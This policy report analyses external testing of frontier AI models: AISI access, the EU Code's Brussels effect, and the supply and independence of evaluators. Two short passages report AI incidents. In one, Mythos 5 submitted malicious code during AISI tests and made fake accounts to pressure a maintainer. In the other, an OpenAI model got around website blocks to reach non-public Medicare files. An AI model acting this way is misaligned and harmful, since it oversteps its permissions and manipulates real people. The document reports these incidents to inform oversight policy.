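AISI has no legal powers but has tested many models. In December 2025 it said it had evaluated more than 30, though not necessarily before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies haven't always given AISI much time to test, and it had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

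The number of completed tests also doesn't show how many models AISI requested but did not receive. In the best-documented refusal, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to selected US organisations on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week.

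The refusal was part of a wider US policy. According to a Politico report of 24 September, relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, lists the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The American evaluator METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, so the White House apparently objected to early access for a foreign government rather than to outside testing.

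The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan's department confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by then.

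Even a temporary hold can defeat the purpose of a pre-deployment evaluation. If US agencies finish their review on the day of release, AISI can start only once customers have the model, too late for its findings to influence the decision to release it.

### Whether the missing bill mattered

The early history fits the view that expecting a law leads companies to accept testing. In the spring of 2024, when the government had no plans for a bill, AISI reportedly struggled to get access to some models. Labour promised legislation that July, and by December AISI had tested OpenAI's o1 before release. But AISI was a new organisation in early 2024, and companies may have needed time to agree terms with it and trust it with their models.

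Companies were evidently willing to cooperate with AISI without a British bill close to passing. Ministers had delayed the bill twice by July 2025, yet AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later and was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026. Companies had other reasons to cooperate, since AISI gave them expert testing and found flaws they could fix.

One reply is that the threat of a bill never disappeared. Ministers had only postponed the bill, and a company that refused to cooperate would have given them a reason to revive it. In Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, an unlikely bill can prompt more voluntary effort than a likelier one, so a bill that was becoming less likely could encourage voluntary testing, at least until the threat became too weak to matter.

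Another possible explanation is that the EU's duties, which began in August 2025, only weeks after the British bill's second delay, hid a fall in testing. They could also have hidden one after the US revocation. If the British bill's fading prospects led Larkfield to give AISI five fewer days while the EU duties led it to give five more, AISI's access would look unchanged.

The September interruption suggests that companies respond most to the government with the most power over them. The White House's request was not a law, but Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to take the request seriously, because the US had temporarily banned foreign users from two of its models in June (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Access returned when the White House changed its mind, apparently before the British government had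 proposed its new clause. This supports the idea that companies act on what they expect governments to do, but Anthropic seems to have been influenced more by the prospect of US action than by that of a British statute.

AISI could help show whether the threat of a British law affected companies' willingness to give it access to their models by publishing a log of its requests. For each model, the log would give the date AISI asked for access, the date it received the model, the version it got and any refusal. If the threat had an effect, access should have improved after July 2024 and worsened after the delays to the legislation in 2025.

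Comparing models that a company releases in the EU with those it does not would help separate the British and European explanations. If AISI got ten days with Larkfield's other models but only five with one that Larkfield kept out of Europe, the European duties would be a plausible reason for the difference. This inference would require Larkfield to treat the models alike in other respects, however, and a model it keeps out of Europe may well be unusual, as Mythos 5.1 was.

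### The case for and against enforcement powers

Supporters of the current arrangement can argue that companies speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. Larkfield might show AISI a half-finished model and admit that one of its safeguards doesn't work. If AISI could fine the company for what it found, Larkfield's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer first.

Voluntary testing can also adapt faster. AISI and a company can agree to test for a newly identified danger without waiting for Parliament, whereas a statute has to define in advance which models it covers and what the tester may ask for.

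Recruitment is also a concern. Narayan says AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted top talent despite paying less than private companies. Researchers who came to study the newest models might be less keen to gather evidence for penalties. However, losing access to those models would also make the job less attractive, so this argument holds only while companies keep sharing them.

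AISI and developers have to trust each other, and AISI had a serious accident in July 2026, when models took unauthorised actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted, and AISI has since strengthened the security of its tests. Under a voluntary system, a company that thinks AISI's laboratory is unsafe can withhold its model until the problems are fixed. A law that compelled access would remove that option, so it would also need to set security standards for AISI.

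The case for statutory powers is that companies may refuse testing when it matters most, because their motive to refuse is strongest when they are in a hurry or suspect that the results will be bad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. For example, if AISI found that Larkfield's model could help with a cyberattack, Larkfield could still release it the next morning.

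Narayan's speech, perhaps unintentionally, supports giving AISI legal powers. He compared today's AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Narayan used this history to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has no legal right to see a model, even though it has far more experts.

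Parliament could separate the two roles by letting a regulator order a company to provide its model while AISI carried out the tests. AISI's researchers would then not have to impose penalties, and a company could no longer refuse a test without consequences. Larkfield would still be somewhat less frank with AISI, knowing that anything it said might reach the regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that AISI rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and to research ways of verifying companies' claims. That would protect AISI against another interruption, but would not give the government a way to see a model that a company wanted to withhold.

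## Whether EU expectations change testing outside the EU

Most leading AI developers are based outside the EU, but European rules often affect how companies behave in the rest of the world. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" and described two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because this is easier than treating Europe separately. In the de jure form, other governments pass similar laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022).

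If external evaluation follows the same pattern, outsiders may be testing models used by American or Japanese customers partly because of a European rule.

### Bradford's conditions

Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules worldwide when five conditions hold:

- the EU market is too large to give up;
- the EU has the expertise and powers to write workable rules and enforce them;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
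- companies can't escape the rules by moving, as an investor might by taking money abroad;
- companies can't cheaply make one version of the product for Europe and another for everyone else.

The EU's market of about 450 million people is probably large enough to keep frontier AI companies from leaving. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had little reason to sign the Code if they had planned to leave.

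The EU's capacity to enforce the rules is more doubtful. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the EU's computation threshold at about 33 in July 2025. That is roughly one staff member per model, and the number of models has presumably grown since.

The EU goes further than the US states in asking for outsiders to test models, but it does so only in the voluntary Code, not in the Act itself. If a company complied with the Act using only its own staff and then did the same everywhere, it would spread a European rule but not external evaluation.

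The Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so companies can avoid it only by withholding the model. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that their willingness to do so depends partly on demand. If compliance made AI products so expensive or so much worse that European customers stopped buying them, the market would shrink and companies would be more willing to leave it. Outside testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, so it is unlikely to have this effect by itself.

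The last condition, that companies can't cheaply split the product by region, is the most important one for external evaluation.

### One test for a worldwide release

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must apply the Code to each model rather than to each product or country (CSET, 2025). Building a separate frontier model for Europe would be too expensive, so external tests done for the EU also cover the model used elsewhere.

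The test results are also useful outside the EU. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, might learn from testers that its model can help someone make a dangerous virus. If it retrains the model to remove that ability, customers in Texas get the safer model as well, because Larkfield would save nothing by keeping the flaw in the American version.

But a company can still release a model later in the EU than elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield expects its next model to earn $60 million a month, including $12 million from the EU, and outside testing would add a month to the schedule. Delaying only the EU launch would cost Larkfield $12 million in lost sales, compared with $60 million for delaying it everywhere. A staggered launch could cause other losses, though, for instance if multinational customers wanted the model in all their offices on the same day. If the testers could work while Larkfield's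 engineers were still preparing the launch, testing would cause no delay and Larkfield would have no reason to stagger the release.

With a staggered launch, the tests would still take place and might lead to improvements. But American customers would have used the model for a month before the results arrived, so for them the tests would not have been a pre-deployment evaluation.

Companies can also limit some safeguards to one region. Retraining changes the model itself, but a filter that blocks dangerous questions is usually separate software, so Larkfield could switch it on only for European users. Doing so might embarrass the company, but it would not have to pay to train a second model.

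The de facto effect should therefore be strongest for what testers learn and for changes to the model, and weaker for the timing of tests.

### Models and companies that the argument may miss

Companies have already delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. These cases show that large companies will treat Europe separately when a rule is troublesome enough, although neither involved outside testing and both came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

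More recently, Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. The Code's requirement for outside evaluators applies before a company places a model on the EU market, so a US-only release does not trigger it. Companies are likely to restrict a release in this way when a model is unusually dangerous, so the requirement may not cover some of the models that most need testing.

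Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar problem. A developer could use a powerful model for months to write code or do research before selling access. California's duty to summarise risks from internal use is more directly relevant to outside tests of such models than European law.

CSET suggests that the Code also shows companies that didn't sign it how much depth and rigour the regulator is likely to expect. This could explain why Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but the other participants were American competitors, so peer pressure is at least as plausible.

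Chinese developers fit the argument least well. None of the leading ones was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Many publish their models' weights, so anyone in Europe can download a model even if the developer has no European office and earns almost nothing there. The Act may well apply to such a release, but a fine would be hard to collect, and the developer would have little European revenue to protect. Siegmann and Anderljung also note that companies often already make products for the Chinese market, so keeping a separate version there would add little cost.

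### How the 2022 forecast has fared

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to produce both forms of the Brussels effect. They expected the clearest de facto effect among large US technology companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. It is too early to judge this part of the forecast because the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems.

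They were more cautious about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The proposal did not class these as high-risk, but they thought developers might still adapt them so that customers' products would meet EU requirements by default. They also said legislators might add rules for the models themselves, which the legislators later did. Those rules now apply, while many of the rules that seemed more important in 2022 do not.

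The forecast for the United States has been less accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the US was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU, and that China was more likely than the US to copy European rules. The US still has no stricter federal law, but Illinois will require yearly compliance audits, which neither the AI Act nor the Code does. They also mentioned a possible "California effect", in which Californian rules would influence federal ones. California's clearest influence on rules about outside evaluators has so far been in New York.

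### Laws and proposals in other countries

A de jure effect on external evaluation would mean that other governments had taken their rules on outside testers from the EU. Their laws differ considerably on this point.

| Jurisdiction | Status | What it asks for from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Act enforceable since August 2026; Code voluntary | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
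| California and New York | In effect from January 2026 and January 2027 | Companies must disclose outsiders' role |
| Illinois | Audit duty from January 2028 | A yearly compliance audit |
| South Korea | In effect since January 2026 | Companies offering "high-impact" AI should try to obtain outside verification or certification |
| Japan | In effect since 2025 | No duty to use outside testers |
| Australia | Announced in November 2026 | Companies would have to permit independent evaluations |

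South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. This requirement resembles Article 55 of the EU Act, and neither requires outsiders to do the work. Japan's law mainly promotes AI development. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines.

Australia's plan comes closest to the Code. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and legal standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, as reported in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the six duties. Companies would have to:

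- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- permit independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

If Parliament passes the plan, outside evaluation will be a direct legal duty in Australia, whereas in Europe it comes from a voluntary code. But the Code requires Larkfield to look for evaluators itself, while under a duty only to permit evaluations, it could wait for someone to ask. If nobody did, it would comply with the law without any outside testing. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which would work with the new regulator, might request evaluations. The government has not said who would choose the evaluators, how long they would have, or whether they would start before release.

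It is also unclear when the duties would begin, and companies have little to prepare for until they see a draft. The duties may become part of a wider set of Australian Standards for AI, which Austrade, the government's investment agency, expects to become law in early 2027 (*Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*). But EconoTimes reported that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation when Albanese announced the six duties.

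### Copying or parallel drafting

Two countries can pass similar laws because one copied the other, or because both drew on the same ideas. Copying is easiest to detect in details that legislators would be unlikely to choose independently, such as an unusual phrase or a somewhat arbitrary number.

South Korea's implementing decree sets its computation threshold at 10^26 operations, as do the US order of 2023 and the three state laws, while the EU's threshold is 10^25. Legislators outside Europe did not copy the EU's threshold, but either followed the American figure or chose it independently.

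The wording on outside evaluators also suggests a source other than the EU. New York took its disclosure clause from California. California's requirement that companies explain how they use third parties resembles the promise companies made in Seoul, more than a year before the Commission published the Code. Drafters in Brussels and Sacramento could both have started from that promise.

Australia's list gives more support to the idea of European influence. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan using "safety and security framework", the Code's term for a company's risk management document. The duties on risk, incidents and security also match most of Article 55. However, a requirement to publish the framework is closer to California's law, since the Code normally requires companies to publish only a summary, and only in some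 cases. The Australian government may have borrowed from both.

In January 2024, before the AI Act became law, the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. Later that year, its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* noted that governments abroad were introducing new rules for AI. This shows that officials were following developments in other countries, but not that they copied a particular law.

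An accident seems to have determined the timing of the new duties. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. The files held aggregated statistics linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but no personal details. After OpenAI reported the incident, the government ordered a review in September. White describes the new duties as the government's response.

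The accident was only one reason for the plan. In July, the Prime Minister of Australia had already promised national standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, and these would build on the government's expectations for data centres. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that by October the consultation also covered the safety of frontier models. Some of the wording may have come from European rules, but the domestic accident better explains why the government acted in November.

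### The Paris Call

European rules can also spread through international agreements. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to promote its approach in international negotiations, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent chance to see whether this has worked. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 at which the declaration was agreed.

The promise on outside testing in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is heavily qualified. Under the declaration, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives testers a week could reasonably say that it already complies.

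In a stronger, more general passage of the declaration, the signatories commit to following safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A government could use this to recognise the EU Code as its own standard, but the declaration does not require it to. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare testers' work across countries.

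The declaration refers to several earlier initiatives, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and an appeal for control of frontier models. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than 20 countries had issued that appeal on 21 September and that France had not signed it. The declaration mentions neither the AI Act nor the Code, so any influence the EU's rules had on it is unacknowledged.

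The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and states that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

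Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google had already signed the EU Code, which commits signatories to much more, so its absence doesn't mean that it rejects outside testing. Meta has signed neither. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. The declaration added little on outside testing for companies that had already signed the Code.

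### Influence from the United States on Brussels

In the Brussels effect, rules spread outward from the EU, but some of the Code's content came from elsewhere. Soder and Prović argue that the Code is meant more to give legal force to norms that were already emerging internationally than to export new European rules. For example, the framework the Code requires mirrors the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. A company that follows the Code outside Europe may therefore partly be following American practice that the EU adopted.

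CSET, by contrast, says the safety chapter goes far beyond what companies were doing in 2025. It cites one assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both descriptions can be accurate. Outside testing began before the Code, but the Code's example of 20 business days for testing and its protection of evaluators against retaliation go beyond what companies usually offered. European influence should therefore be visible in the length and terms of outside testing, rather than in whether it happens.

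The US government has also resisted foreign rules on American AI companies. Soder and Prović note that CAISI's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. If it made the same request about European evaluators, a company might have to choose between its own government and a regulator that could fine it. The Commission's legal powers make it harder to ignore than AISI, but a company could avoid the conflict by delaying the model's release in Europe.

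The EU may also have weakened its influence by postponing the high-risk duties, because a company that expects further delays has less reason to reorganise its worldwide testing around an EU deadline.

The two Claude Sonnet releases of 2025 provide little evidence that the Code made external testing longer. Better evidence of a Brussels effect would be an American developer giving external testers 20 business days to test a model it did not plan to sell in Europe.

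## Whether there are enough qualified evaluators

If every signatory gave outsiders the 20 business days that the Code suggests, evaluators would need many more staff than they do when companies allow a week. A company that wants to comply early also has to find a suitable evaluator who is available.

### How many testers the laws would need

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. Turning that into a number of testers takes some guesswork. Suppose that:

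- ten companies each release three models a year that are clearly better than their predecessors (OpenAI released at least three major models in 2026, but other developers may release fewer);
- each model needs outside tests for three of the Code's four specified risks and is exempt from the fourth because it is similar enough to an earlier model;
- each test takes four people 40 business days, half of them for preparation and writing up;
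- each tester works 220 days a year.

This makes 90 tests a year, or 14,400 days of work, which would take about 65 full-time testers. With five companies, two models each and two risks per model, the number of testers needed falls to 15. With 15 companies, four models each and all four risks, it rises to 175. The drafting experts also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computation threshold. If companies released 100 such models a year and each needed three tests, the work would take about 220 testers.

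The busiest weeks require more evaluators than an annual average suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026. If each model had needed four testers for each of three risks, 36 people would have been testing at about the same time, 12 of them on biological weapons.

The Illinois audits will add less to the demand for evaluators. If eight companies qualify as large frontier developers in 2028 and each audit takes five people 60 business days, the audits will require the equivalent of 11 full-time auditors. Accounting firms could supply many of them, since much of the work is checking records.

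Meeting voluntary commitments could take more people than complying with the Illinois law. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and produce a detailed public report at least every quarter. Keeping a permanent team of five at each of the same eight companies would take 40 people.

### Who can do the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The table lists the main organisations that have tested frontier models and how many staff each had at that time.

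| Organisation | Speciality | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Models' ability to work alone; companies' internal monitoring | 21–50 | Commitments of about $71 million raised in six months of 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception | 15–20 | Not recorded |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| AISI | Broad, with a focus on security | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year from the UK government |
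| CAISI | National security threats | Far fewer than AISI | $10 million a year from the US government |

METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 employees. Even with 70, supplying the 65 testers in the middle estimate would have taken nearly all of them, including managers and people doing basic research. There were probably enough people worldwide to supply that many testers, but many would have had to drop other work.

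Brundage and colleagues similarly think evaluators could probably cover the whole industry at the lower assurance levels in their paper, but not immediately at the highest. Evaluators already choose between requests based partly on how dangerous a model might be and how much they would learn from testing it. A company whose model resembles a rival's might therefore wait longer for a tester, although the same provisions of the Code apply to both.

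Evaluators are scarcer in some specialities than in others. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators with non-public access mostly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and for deception. Harmful manipulation of the public, which every signatory must also consider, gets less attention.

Finding qualified testers seems harder than paying for them. If a tester costs $500,000 a year, including computing, the 65 testers in the middle case would cost $32.5 million a year. Ten companies splitting that equally would each pay $3.25 million, or about 0.16% of annual revenue for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. METR's $71 million would pay for 47 such testers for three years, but METR would have to find them while AI companies try to hire the same people.

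Evaluators can also do more with their existing staff by sharing tests. Open Philanthropy, a charity that funded several sets of test tasks, reports that the British and American government institutes used some of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. A shared test saves design work, but someone still has to run it properly and interpret the results. AI agents might do some of this, although METR and Redwood Research found them often unreliable when investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

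### Governments compete for the same people

AISI is the largest tester in the table and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter attribute AISI's success in hiring to a recruitment team that approached leading researchers directly, sometimes in California, and to faster hiring and unusually high pay for government work.

They urged the European Commission to do the same and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, within a team of 200 implementing the whole Act. Shortly before enforcement began, the office's evaluation unit had 36. Reaching 100 would mean hiring 64 more people, almost as many as all outside testing would require in the middle estimate. Not all of them would have to be testers, but the AI Office would be recruiting from the same field that companies need for their external evaluations.

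The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It would probably recruit them from the same organisations, and a group that had just tested a model for its developer could hardly give the Commission a fresh opinion. The Commission left the requirements for these experts out of its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies. Placing three people at each of ten companies would take 30 staff, nearly the whole evaluation unit.

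American officials have another source of testers in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists points out that these centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers but also means companies can't simply hire them.

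A company could use a government institute as its outside evaluator, but it would not control when the institute was available. AISI lost early access to several American models in September 2026 because of a White House request. A developer that had counted on AISI for its European release would have needed a replacement within weeks.

### Why expertise and independence conflict

The Code's list of qualifications for outside evaluators covers skill, security and confidentiality. Suitable expertise for an evaluation team could be, for example, a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. The independence requirement is in the glossary, which defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control when reaching conclusions.

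Few existing testers would clearly meet a strict reading of that definition. Any group that tests unreleased models depends on developers for access, and some also depend on them for money. The AI Office is therefore working on a scoring system. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it in July and, according to the European Commission, suggested ways to clarify the criteria for financial and management independence.

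Other regimes set different limits on evaluators' ties to AI companies. Illinois bars any financial interest between a company and its auditor but lets the company pay for the audit. California requires companies to disclose the role of outside evaluators but does not define the term. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, says that AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it.

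In financial auditing, regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An AI evaluator with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and 11 to stay below 10%. But there may be only 5 to 15 frontier companies to work for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI evaluators, or that evaluators could also work for companies outside the frontier.

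The experts' finances cause a similar problem. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and still hold shares. Banning them all might leave too few testers, and a former employee of a private company may not be able to sell shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company, while recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under supervision and disclose their interests. They acknowledge that the lead could end up as a figurehead while a subcontractor does the actual work. Making lead auditors sign their findings might help, as it has in financial auditing.

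Donations reduce evaluators' dependence on fees but can create other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The test for conflicts of interest in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test, thinks many would, and compares the arrangement to the owners of oil companies funding the groups that inspect those companies.

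The argument is about public trust and includes no example of an evaluator softening a finding. Still, a regulator that relies on outside evaluations needs the public to believe them. Money from the public or from donors without stakes in AI would help, but Brundage and colleagues report that most funding now comes from philanthropists and the AI companies themselves.

Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, and called for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers could hire the auditors, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could pay them from a levy on all developers. But developers still choose their own auditors under both the Illinois law and the companies' December agreement with the White House.

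### How a shortage weakens or delays the law

The Code excuses a company from external testing if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The fewer evaluators there are, the more often companies can use this exception. The Code requires a proper search but sets no minimum pay or terms, so a company could make an unattractive offer and truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office could challenge this, especially if rivals had found evaluators for the same risk. Companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public can't tell how often they have used the exception.

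Stricter standards could also reduce testing. Suppose a group has the skills to test Larkfield's next model for loss of control, but gets much of its income from Larkfield. If the AI Office rates the group too dependent and nobody else is available, Larkfield can release the model without an outside test for that risk. Under a looser standard, the group could have tested the model despite its financial ties. The AI Office could avoid this by accepting such a group when Larkfield can't find a better one, as long as Larkfield reports the conflict of interest.

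American legislators have responded to the shortage by delaying audit requirements. Illinois set its requirement to start in 2028 partly for this reason, and California's abandoned audit clause would not have applied until 2030. Delay helps only if evaluators expect enough work to justify hiring and training people in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues argue that demand makes the market grow, but that requiring more audits than auditors can do well encourages them to cut corners.

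Companies that hire evaluators before the law requires it could provide some of that demand. There is some evidence that this is happening. METR raised its $71 million during a year in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave it more work, and Accenture has started working with Anthropic. But accidents involving AI agents and the White House accord also increased interest in outside testing, so early compliance is not the full explanation.

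Early contracts could instead leave fewer good testers for other developers. The company-specific assessments that METR listed in 2026, up to early November, all covered Anthropic or OpenAI. A smaller developer that approached METR late that year would have been competing with two large clients that wanted ongoing work.

Sharing evaluators also has limits. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may worry about their secrets reaching a competitor through a shared auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods to protect those secrets, but these could temporarily prevent an evaluator who has worked inside one company from moving to another.

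If qualified evaluators are scarce, a company that wants a good one should book before its rivals do, but a company that wants to avoid outside testing may do better to wait, because waiting makes it easier to show that nobody was available.

### Attempts to expand the supply

The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that develops ways to look inside models. All eight were in the United States or Britain. Bak-Coleman counted twelve members a year later. More groups are cooperating, but some of the new members may have been testing models before they joined.

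The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and a ban on payment that depends on the results. Standard terms can save a new evaluator from negotiating every contract from scratch and make it harder for companies to choose the least demanding evaluator.

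Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it tests, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could close these gaps by changing the text, though stricter rules would exclude some experienced people. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may be lenient with a company in order to be invited back, which would be harder to address.

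Shared testing methods are also at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, expanded its AI consortium to help build an evaluation ecosystem, and one of the consortium's groups is working on a first draft of a testing standard (ANSI, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, 2026). In July an international network of government testing institutes completed its first best-practice guide, which UK AISI (2026) says should support the growing number of third-party evaluators. Such guides can help new evaluators do better work, but they don't provide certification.

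Singapore has gone further by announcing a scheme to accredit private testing firms. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes the scheme as the first in Asia. The firms would test AI systems in areas such as healthcare, finance and hiring, so accreditation would not necessarily show that they could test whether a frontier model can help build a biological weapon.

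Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation specific to frontier AI, with a basic certificate and further ones in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large pool of potential testers who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. An independent body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials, much as a US oversight board has done with the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal.

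More people might also become evaluators if the legal risks were smaller. A company could sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and most evaluators have far less money than the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators might therefore decline to test the most dangerous models. They recommend legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow recognised practices.

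Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while legislators are still learning about the pitfalls. In the United States, two of the three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would rely on independent verification organisations. The draft that preceded one of these bills would have had CAISI license these organisations, a large new job for such a small centre.

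The AI Office's scoring system might become the first official standard for evaluators of frontier models, but the office was still revising it in October 2026. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by 31 December will probably have to choose one without an official list of qualified firms.

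## Whether early compliance has bought influence over the rules

A company that lets outsiders test its models before any law requires it may hope that legislators will base the law on what it already does. The drafting histories of the EU Code and the state laws offer some evidence of whether this has happened, because drafters rewrote the clauses on outside testers and auditors several times and companies commented publicly on some versions.

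### A test for influence

Early compliance has given a company influence over a rule if the final text moved toward what the company had said it wanted and would not have done so without the early compliance. Comparing drafts with the company's letters can often show whether the text moved that way. Showing that early compliance caused the change is harder, because companies also get what they want for other reasons.

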